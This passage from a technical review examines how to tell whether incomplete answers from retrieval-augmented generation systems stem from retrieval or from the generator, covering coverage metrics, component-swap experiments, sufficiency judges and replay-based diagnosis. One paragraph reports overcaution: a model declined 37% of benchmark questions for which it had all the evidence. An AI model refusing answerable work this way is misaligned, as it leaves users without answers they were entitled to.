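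Roughly two-thirds of the fall in transfer rate from 0.326 to 0.275 comes from the larger number of retrieved facts, rather than from the generator using them less well. If the generator's answers had had exactly the same coverage in both cases, the transfer rate would still have fallen to about 0.29 (0.326 × 0.799 / 0.888). Because the transfer rate depends on the retriever as well as the generator, testers should report it alongside retrieval coverage.

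About three in ten of the reference list's links between passages and nuggets are wrong. The perfect selector chooses passages by these links and is then scored on retrieval with the same links, so the wrong ones probably raise its score more than they raise the other two selectors' scores. Because of the wrong links, some of the facts missing from the answer may never have been in the passages.

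Tu and colleagues then kept the ten passages from the estimated selector and changed how the generator used them. After writing its first answer, the generator had to criticise it, name the documents it had underused, and write a new answer of about 18 sentences with those documents pointed out. In the leave example, it would name Birch's policy, which the first draft barely covered. Strict vital recall rose from 0.338 to 0.406 after one such pass and to 0.424 after two. A third pass added nothing.

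The passages were the same throughout, so the whole gain came from better use of them. Length doesn't explain the gain, because asking for 18 sentences in the first draft left the transfer rate unchanged. Accuracy may have fallen, since the share of sentences with support dropped from 0.703 to 0.661 after two passes, but that change was not significant.

Two other versions of the second pass used the answer key, to show what better feedback could achieve. When the generator received the text of the facts it had missed, the transfer rate rose to 0.771, but the share of sentences with support fell to 0.413 because the generator was repeating facts it couldn't trace to a document. When it received only the names of the documents containing the missed facts, strict vital recall rose by 0.083 and support fell much less. The generator's own criticism achieved about 80% of that gain in one pass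 without the answer key.

Even after two passes, the transfer rate was 0.391, so about 60% of the retrieved facts still didn't appear in the answer. The test used a 7-billion-parameter model and a small set of questions, and a stronger model might have used more of the facts in its first draft.

### Measures of retrieval coverage

The standard score for a ranked list, nDCG, gives more credit to relevant documents near the top, but it scores each document separately. Most of the recent work on long answers uses two measures that account for repetition.

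*Subtopic recall* is the share of needed nuggets that appear anywhere in the top *k* documents, which makes it the same thing as retrieval coverage. *α-nDCG* also counts nuggets, but gives less credit to one that a higher-ranked document has already supplied. Its unnormalised form is

$$\alpha\text{-DCG}=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{\log_2(j+1)}\sum_{n\,\in\,d_j}(1-\alpha)^{r(n,j)}$$

where *d*ⱼ is the document at rank *j*, the inner sum runs over the needed nuggets that it states, and *r(n, j)* is the number of higher-ranked documents that state nugget *n*. Dividing by the score of the best possible ranking gives α-nDCG. With α at 0.5, the usual choice, the second document to state a fact earns half credit for it and the third earns a quarter.

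Suppose the collection holds the three originals and a copy of Alder's policy. The table shows how three possible top-three lists score on the six single-source facts.

| Top three | nDCG | α-nDCG | Subtopic recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, Birch, Cedar | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Alder, Cedar, copy of Alder | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Alder, copy of Alder, Cedar | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

All the documents are relevant, so plain nDCG doesn't show that Birch is missing. α-nDCG falls only to 0.88, even though a third of the facts are missing. It also changes with the order of the documents, which matters less when a generator reads them all at once. Subtopic recall is therefore better than α-nDCG for checking whether a system found every source.

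The difference helps explain why the estimated selector barely improved the answers. Compared with a retriever trained only on relevance, Tu and colleagues' full method raised α-nDCG from 0.625 to 0.702, but subtopic recall only from 0.744 to 0.770. Much of the improvement came from moving useful passages up a list that the generator received in full anyway.

Ju, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Search for Coverage* that retrievers tend to return repetitive lists partly because the usual training pulls a question and its relevant documents into one narrow region of the vector space, which favours documents containing similar facts. They instead trained a retriever to prefer documents that answer many of a question's sub-questions, and it covered 10% more nuggets than strong conventional retrievers. The separate selector in the Tu experiment also used this kind of training, so it was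 a demanding baseline.

### Fifteen retrievers and four pipelines

Swapping in two or three retrievers shows whether a particular change helps. To test whether retrieval coverage predicts answer coverage more generally, Samuel and colleagues combined 15 retrieval methods with up to four ways of writing the answer, all using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and a budget of 50 documents. They ran the combinations on 19 report requests from TREC's NeuCLIR track, which searches foreign-language news, and 55 questions from the 2024 RAG track.

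The table shows the correlation across the 15 retrieval methods between average α-nDCG and the average share of nuggets that the answers stated and cited. Most of the pipelines differ in the number of searches they run.

| Pipeline | Report requests | RAG questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Researcher, one query | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| GPT-Researcher, three queries | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Bullet List, ten queries | 0.46 | 0.87 |
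| LangGraph, repeated searches | 0.29 | Not tested |

In the simplest, one-query pipeline, a better retriever usually meant a more complete answer. The link was weakest for LangGraph, which looks for gaps in what it has found and writes new queries to fill them, so it can partly make up for poor initial search results. With plain keyword search, the weakest retrieval method, the one-query pipeline covered 45% of the nuggets in the report requests, LangGraph 49% and Bullet List 57%. However, LangGraph's highest score with any retriever was 0.574, compared with 0.611 for the one-query pipeline.

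Retrieval coverage predicted single answers much less well. When Samuel and colleagues treated every combination of question and retriever as a separate observation, the correlations ranged from 0.26 to 0.56. Some of the variation is noise. In one column of their results, one retriever scored 0.263 while the other 14 scored between 0.51 and 0.62.

Ordinary relevance scores did worse still on the report requests, with correlations between −0.02 and 0.14. On the RAG questions they reached 0.29 to 0.35, close to the figures for coverage. The researchers attribute this to the questions. One asks why trade-offs are important to the success of a business, which a single good document could answer. Counting relevant documents becomes less informative as a question depends more on several sources.

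In a test with video, by contrast, better retrieval coverage went with slightly lower answer coverage for articles about major news events, with correlations between −0.54 and −0.68. Samuel and colleagues suspect that the model relied on what it had already learned about the events, which dated from 2015 to 2023. The answer scores also varied little, from 86.6 to 90.9 out of 100, so the negative correlations may not mean much.

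### Tests of the generator alone

The opposite swap keeps the retrieved passages fixed and changes the model that reads them. The Augmented Generation task in TREC's 2025 RAG track did this. Upadhyay and colleagues describe how the organisers merged the results of two search models, re-ranked them with a third and gave every team the same list of passages for each request. Teams could cite only passages on the list. In a separate task, teams built the whole system, including the retriever.

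Because every team gets the same fixed list, differences in coverage between teams come from what they did after retrieval. The list may still be incomplete. If Birch's policy were missing from it, every team would omit Birch, and the best possible score would be below 100%.

*LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) separates retrieval from use by giving the model passages chosen in advance. Each question comes with at least eight passages of about 512 tokens, some containing the evidence and others only sharing its vocabulary. The order is random, so a model can't benefit from the best passage being first, and the companies and people are fictional, so it can't answer from memory. Of the 114 questions, 60 test whether a model declines to answer when the evidence is missing, contradictory or cut off. GPT-5 had the best overall score, 0.872, but the models tested are now more than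 a year old.

The "integration" category is the closest to a comparison question because it requires facts from two or three passages. One example asks for the salaries at two companies. Most of the larger models scored between 0.75 and 0.92, but all the scores are multiples of one-twelfth, which implies that the category has only 12 questions. GPT-4.1 got all 12 right in English and 10 in Japanese, so the category is too small to rank good models.

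The errors are more informative than the scores. In one question, a model had to extract prices from the rate tables of three meeting-room booking systems, and only Company A's table had notes that changed the price. The model gave the basic fee for all three, which was wrong for Company A. It used every source, so a tester who only checked whether each company appeared in the answer would have missed the mistake.

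Declining to answer can also look like a retrieval failure. Claude Sonnet 4 was the best at refusing when evidence was missing, but in English it also declined 37% of the questions for which it had all the evidence. Someone testing a full system might see an answer claiming that no information was available on Birch and blame the retriever. Running the same generator with the policy in its prompt would show whether the retriever was at fault.

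### Why the results seem to disagree

Banerjee and colleagues found that missing evidence was the main problem. Samuel and colleagues found that better retrieval coverage usually went with better answers, but Tu and colleagues found that a large rise in coverage did not improve answers. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain these conflicting results.

One is the length of the answer. A one-word answer about three news articles is still one word when the retriever finds the third article, so the new fact needs no extra space. In a twelve-sentence answer, each new fact has to fit beside the others or replace one of them. If a generator had room for only four of the six leave facts, retrieving Birch's policy would at best let it replace Cedar's terms with Birch's, and answer coverage would stay at 4/6. But the generator in the Tu experiment did no better when asked for 18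 sentences, so a lack of space can't be the full explanation.

The strength of the generator probably matters more. The same longer list of passages raised GLM-5.2's accuracy by 21.5 points but did not raise Nemotron's. On the LIT-RAGBench integration questions, Llama 3.1 8B, which is about the size of the generator that Tu and colleagues used, got 2 of 12 right in Japanese and 6 in English, while GPT-5 got 10 in both. *Not All RAGs Are Created Equal* (2026), a study of programming tasks, found that the generator limited how well the whole system could perform, and that code-writing performance often peaked at three retrieved documents because further ones added noise. The Tu result may therefore describe small models better than the leading ones.

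The effect of missing a source also depends on the question. A MultiHop-RAG question depends on a few facts from different articles, and missing one can make the answer wrong. Many of the 2024 TREC questions are broad enough that one document is enough for an acceptable answer, and an extra nugget adds little to a long list.

The last difference is the range of retrieval quality. The published scores from the Samuel experiment cover the 2024 TREC questions, which Tu and colleagues also used. For the one-query pipeline, subtopic recall and answer coverage have a correlation of 0.79 across the 15 retrieval methods. Three of those methods start from keyword search and have a subtopic recall between 0.71 and 0.82, while the other twelve lie between 0.87 and 0.94. Without the three weak ones, the correlation falls to about 0.27. A narrower range usually lowers a correlation, but this is a steep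 fall. The strong correlation mostly reflects the worse answers that result from poor retrieval, and it is much weaker evidence that improving an already good retriever helps.

This accounts for some of the disagreement with the Tu experiment, where retrieval coverage was already about 0.80 before the swap. A linear fit across all 15 methods suggests that each extra point of subtopic recall adds about half a point of answer coverage. The perfect selector raised retrieval coverage by 0.089, so the fit predicts a rise of about 0.04 in answer coverage. Answer coverage fell by 0.02, with a margin of error of about 0.04, so even the top of the range is a gain of only 0.02, half the prediction. The small generator and the short answer are the most likely reasons for the rest of the disagreement. Repeating the experiment with a leading model would test whether the small generator is one of them.

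## Finding the cause of a single incomplete answer

Component-swapping experiments show where a system loses sources on average, but not why a particular answer omits Birch. A system that loses sources mostly during the search may still have lost this one while writing the answer. The developer can check the run's log, which contains the queries, the retrieved passages and, if the system searches repeatedly, the model's reasoning between searches.

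### The usual order of questions

Jiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doctor-RAG*, diagnose failed runs of agentic systems by asking three questions in order:

1. Is the answer right but in the wrong form? This is a format error.
2. Did the retrieved passages contain enough to answer the question? If so, the model made a reasoning error.
3. If not, was the search query a sensible one? If a specific query with the right names failed to bring back the evidence, the retriever is at fault. If the query rested on an invented name or an unsupported assumption, or was too vague, it is a search error.

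If a run contains several errors, the earliest one counts.

For a long answer, the developer first checks whether the omission is real, since a grader can overlook a fact and a length limit can cut one off. The developer then looks for Birch's policy among the passages. If it is there, the generator left it out. If it isn't, and the system searched for "Birch parental leave", the retriever missed it. If the system searched only for Alder and Cedar, the mistake was in the model's plan. *From Sufficiency to Reflection* (2025) describes two ways this happens. A model may stop searching when it has only part of the evidence, or because it mistakes an irrelevant passage for a match.

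Jiao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to make these diagnoses by imitating a larger one, Qwen3.5-Plus. The two agreed on 81.3% of failures. Agreement was 94.9% for format errors, 89.1% for retriever errors, 70.7% for reasoning errors and only 62.0% for search errors, which require judging why the model wrote a query. The comparison used no human labels, so these figures show how well the small model copies the large one, and any systematic mistake it copied would count as correct.

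The repair results are a more independent check. The system redid only the part of each run diagnosed as faulty. This repaired 22.1% of failures when the diagnosis matched the larger model's and 10.5% when it didn't. Rerunning the question from scratch repaired between 6.9% and 16.6%, depending on the setup, so repairs based on a mismatched diagnosis did about as well as rerunning without one.

Other researchers divide the pipeline into more stages. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) has separate stages for cutting documents into passages and re-ranking results. *FAIR-RAG* (2025) traces most of its retrieval failures to information that was missing from the collection. Under the three questions above, these would count as retriever errors, although no retriever could fix them. A developer should therefore check first that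 the collection contains Birch's policy.

The mix of causes also varies too much for a developer to guess from published figures. *FAIR-RAG* attributes 32.5% of its failures to retrieval and 31.0% to generation, but the retrieval share rises to 47% on simple factual questions. *TaSR-RAG* (2026) reports that 64.5% of its failures occur after retrieval and re-ranking.

### Judging whether the evidence was sufficient

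The second question is the hardest to automate. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a set of passages sufficient if the question has a plausible answer given the information in them. A judge can apply this definition without knowing the correct answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged sufficiency with 93% accuracy on 115 human-labelled examples.

The definition works less well when the question doesn't name the information needed to answer it. Like a grader with no list of firms, a judge who sees only Alder's policy would call the evidence sufficient for "Which firms in the collection give at least 15 weeks?"

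Joren and colleagues also tried a cheaper model that could read only 1,600 tokens at a time, and counted the evidence as sufficient if any one piece was. On a comparison question, that rule could reject a complete set of policies because no single piece answers the question. *SURE-RAG* (2026) instead treats sufficiency as a property of the whole set, so removing one required passage changes the verdict. Its F1, averaged over its verdicts, was 0.9075 on a version of HotpotQA built to test this.

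Chen and colleagues, whose 12 models often answered without enough evidence, built a small, fast judge that scores the evidence before the generator runs. They designed it around three ways evidence falls short: a part of the question has no support, the passages are on topic but contain no answer, or the facts are spread over several passages. Given a sufficient and an insufficient set of passages, the judge scored the sufficient one higher 83.7% of the time, where chance is 50%. GPT-6 Luna, asked directly, reached 78.4%. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, because Luna's yes-or-no verdicts tied on 26% to 57% of the pairs, and each tie counted as half. On passages from real retrievers, the two were nearly level, at 81.3% and 80.0%.

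A diagnosis also requires a verdict on a single set, which is harder than ranking two. When the team used their judge to decide whether the 12 generators should answer, the share of insufficient cases that got an answer fell only from 63.6% to 51.1%, and the share of sufficient cases that got one fell from 86.1% to 78.3%.

If the judge is wrong about whether the evidence was sufficient, it attributes the omission to the wrong component. The judge in *S2G-RAG* (2026), which decides whether a system should keep searching, accepted insufficient evidence 6.44% of the time but rejected sufficient evidence 31.60% of the time. This imbalance is reasonable during a search, where a wrong rejection leads to one more query, but in a diagnosis many of the generator's omissions would be wrongly attributed to the retriever.

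A judge can also do well on a test for the wrong reason. In one dataset that Chen and colleagues examined, counting the passages was enough to identify the sufficient set 89.1% of the time. If a tester creates every insufficient case by deleting a policy, a judge may learn to count policies.

### Changing one step and resuming the run

Reading a log can suggest a cause, but it can't distinguish the cause from other events in the same run. Several methods therefore change a step and rerun the steps after it. *CausalFlow* (2026) holds a step responsible if at least one replacement for it turns the failure into a success. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) resamples the step, measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts, and uses Shapley values to divide credit among steps that interact.

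To test whether diagnosis finds the true cause, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, planted the cause themselves. They took recorded runs of systems that search in several steps and altered one step in one of seven ways:

- removing the retrieved passages
- replacing them with off-topic ones
- replacing the query with one that had drifted from the question
- adding a confident false claim
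- adding outdated evidence
- changing one fact in an otherwise relevant passage
- forcing the system to answer early

The system then resumed from the next step and could search again, so the fault could spread or later searches could repair it. In the main experiment, which used four of these faults, Claude Haiku 4.5 still answered 82% to 84% of three-step MuSiQue questions correctly. In separate runs with one changed fact, systems recovered about 70% of the time if the fault was in the first or second step, but only 27% if it was in the third. These rates may be too high, because the researchers altered only the run's copy of a passage and a later search could still find the correct text in the collection.

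For the runs that did fail, they asked which method could name the altered step. The table shows the results of the main experiment.

| Method | Fault in step 1 (43 failures) | Step 2 (36) | Step 3 (21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame the earliest step whose passages lack the answer's words | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| Have a language model read the log | 26% | 25% | 43% |
| Repair one step at a time and keep the later ones | 51% | 25% | 48% |

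The word-matching rule does well on step 1 only because it picked step 1 for 96% of all failures. (The paper labels this rule Doctor-RAG, but it is a simple stand-in for Jiao and colleagues' trained model.) Choosing among three steps at random would be right about a third of the time, so neither of the other methods was much better than chance on later steps. All three methods were also given the correct answer, which a developer investigating a real failure may not have.

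Results depend on whether the later steps are kept or redone after a repair. When the fault was a changed fact in step 2, repairing a step and keeping the later ones identified the right step in 59% of 51 failures. Repairing a step and letting the system redo the later ones identified it in only 14%. The second method tries the earliest step first and stops as soon as the answer is correct. Redoing everything after step 1 probably removes the fault in step 2 as well, so the method wrongly identifies step 1 as the cause.

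In one of their examples, the methods disagreed about which step caused the failure. The question asks for the president of the new country that set up a truth commission with the country where Satyo Husodo was born. The system had worked out Indonesia in step 1, East Timor in step 2 and Francisco Guterres in step 3. After the researchers changed "East Timor" to "Chris Harrison" in step 2, it replied that the name of the president was not provided. Word matching identified step 1 as the cause, the language model step 3, the first repair method step 2 and the second repair method step 1.

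### Looking inside the generator

Another approach is to examine how the generator combines its evidence. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) used circuit tracing, which estimates how much the model's internal representation of each token contributes to later ones and to the answer. The result is an *attribution graph*, a network of tokens joined by weighted links. They built graphs for 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each of three sets of multi-step questions.

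Correct answers had longer chains of influence, spread over more tokens, than incorrect answers, which had more disconnected fragments and more influence concentrated in a single token. A classifier trained on the graphs was on average 11.53% more accurate at spotting wrong answers than the model was when judging its own work. But the researchers didn't control what the retriever returned. Some wrong answers may have come from prompts that lacked a needed passage, in which case the graphs would differ because the inputs did.

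A follow-up on 667 MuSiQue questions is better evidence, because every prompt mixed supporting passages with irrelevant ones. When the model answered wrongly, it had tended to connect the question to similar-looking text in the passages before fully processing the question. The researchers then adjusted the model's attention to strengthen its processing of the question and weaken the early influence of the passages. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, or about 34 more correct answers.

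This supports their account of how the model goes wrong in general. It is less useful for explaining a particular omission, because an attribution graph traces tokens that the model wrote, and an answer that never mentions Birch has no Birch token to trace. The method also needs access to the model's internals, and the team tested only 8-billion-parameter models.

### Correct answers without the evidence

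A retrieval failure can go unnoticed when the answer is right anyway. Joren and colleagues found that leading models of 2024 answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly with insufficient context. They attribute these correct answers to causes including lucky guesses, memory, passages that filled a gap in what the model already knew, and mistakes by the judge.

For this reason, *Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG* (Jonah, Akinseloyin and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy separately for questions where the retriever found every listed source and questions where it didn't. The figures below are for the paper's basic text-only system, averaged over four generators.

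| Questions | Accuracy with every source | Accuracy with a source missing |
|---|---|---|
| Pages of scientific articles (PubLayNet) | 56.5% | 0% |
| Several computer-science papers (SPIQA) | 84.7% | 58.4% |
| HotpotQA, bridge | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| HotpotQA, comparison | 95.3% | 71.4% |

When a source is missing, accuracy is highest on the comparison questions (71.4%), as one would expect if a model can often guess between two options. But the retriever missed a source for only 7 of the 50 comparison questions, so that figure comes from four generators answering the same 7 questions. The 0% for PubLayNet comes from only three questions, which is weak support for the paper's contrast between obscure and well-known documents.

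Separate reporting can also mislead when the retriever changes. Jonah and colleagues added a step that fetched extra passages about the people and things named in a question. On the bridge questions, the share of questions with every source retrieved rose from 22% to 46%, and overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 65.5%. But accuracy on questions with every source fell from 97.7% to 91.3%, probably because the questions that gained a full set of sources were harder than those that already had one.

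Checking whether a system retrieved every source is only approximate. For SPIQA, a source is a whole paper, which has about 85 passages on average, and retrieving any one of them counts as finding the paper. A generator could therefore be blamed for leaving out a paragraph it never received. The list of sources may also omit a copy of a fact, so a system can answer correctly without a listed source and without relying on memory. Even the full set of listed sources may not be enough to answer the question. Joren and colleagues' judge rated 55.4% of MuSiQue's contexts insufficient, although the dataset itself supplies the passages. Either the judge was too strict or those passages leave some steps for the reader to fill in.

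### Several causes in one answer

A long answer can lose different facts for different reasons. Suppose the system splits Birch's policy into two passages and retrieves only the one that gives the length of leave, and the answer still covers only Alder and Cedar.

| Missing nugget | In the retrieved passages? | Where the system lost it |
|---|---|---|
| Birch gives 12 weeks | Yes | In the writing |
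| Birch pays 60% | No | In the search, or when it cut the document |
| Alder pays the most | No, and the passages can't establish it | Follows from the missing pay terms |

The evidence is insufficient, so the usual order of questions leads to a single label for this run, retriever error. That label doesn't show that the system also lost a fact when it wrote the answer.

The passages here are only partly sufficient, since they contain five of the six single-source facts. *MARA* (2026) uses three labels (sufficient, partially sufficient and insufficient), but a report with 16 nuggets would nearly always be labelled partially sufficient. Retrieval coverage is more informative, and a list of the missing nuggets is better still. Joren and colleagues acknowledge that they studied question answering, not summaries, and suggest replacing their yes-or-no label with a score.

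In systems that search repeatedly, it can even be hard to tell search failures from reasoning failures. If an early passage wrongly suggests that Birch has merged with Cedar, the model may never search for Birch. The missing policy then looks like a retrieval failure and the missing query like a reasoning failure, although both happened because the model relied on the misleading passage.

### A deployed system

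Most of this research uses questions written for tests. In *The Coverage Illusion*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) studied the Danish National Encyclopedia, which has about 240,000 articles and a RAG system with real users. They asked how often a language model had to rewrite or expand a query for the search to work.

Unlike a plain vector search, this system can return no documents, and it then declines to answer. On 1,000 real queries, combined word and vector search returned at least one document for 72.2%, so only 27.8% needed help from a language model. Synthetic queries had suggested that over 90% would, but the two figures don't seem to measure the same thing. On synthetic keyword queries, the best method returned documents for roughly 93% to 95%, and the combined search trailed it by 32.9 points. If we count only the queries where the combined search returned nothing, as with the real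 queries, about 40% of these would have needed help, which is still more than 27.8% but much closer.

Hussain and Nielbo also trained models to predict from the query alone which search method to use. Their best classifier recovered only 2.4% of the possible improvement, because whether a query needs help depends on what the collection contains. Running the lightweight search first and calling the language model only if nothing came back worked better. This scored 4.08 on a five-point quality scale, compared with 3.94 for always using the most compute-intensive method, and took 31.8% less time.

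That rule catches empty results but not incomplete ones, because "coverage" in this study means that the search returned at least one document. A search that found Alder's policy and missed the other two would pass. Requiring at least two or three documents before stopping lowered quality slightly, from 4.03 to 3.98. Many of the real queries were short phrases such as "Human anatomy", for which one good article may be enough, so the study gives little indication of how often users of deployed systems receive answers based on only some of the relevant sources.

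### What one run can establish

If the required documents are known, a developer can use the log to check, without any judgement, whether Birch's policy was in the collection, whether any query mentioned Birch, and whether the policy reached the prompt. To show that one of these steps caused the omission, the developer needs to rerun the system, and a rerun can produce a complete answer by chance.

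In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) control for luck when they test corrections to failed runs by agents that do back-office work such as issuing refunds. They restore the exact state before a chosen step, substitute a corrected action and let the agent finish, repeating this five times. They also run the original action five times and subtract its success rate from that of the corrected action. On 62 failures, the best of 13 models chose corrections that raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, and five of the failures were not repaired by any model. A successful repair shows where the run could be rescued, which may not be where it first went wrong. For example, one last search for Birch might fix the answer even though the model left Birch out of its plan at the start.

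A restored state can look identical to the original and still lead to a different run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, restored saved states in a test environment whose tools failed at random. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but at the higher failure rate they diverged from the original run in 20 of 24 cases. The saved state had left out the position of the random number generator, and saving that as well removed every difference. Exact replay may be impossible with commercial models that run on a provider's servers. In that case, a developer has to run the original and the changed version several times each and compare how often Birch appears. If it appears in nine out of ten unchanged reruns, the omission was mostly chance, and there may be no single faulty step to find.
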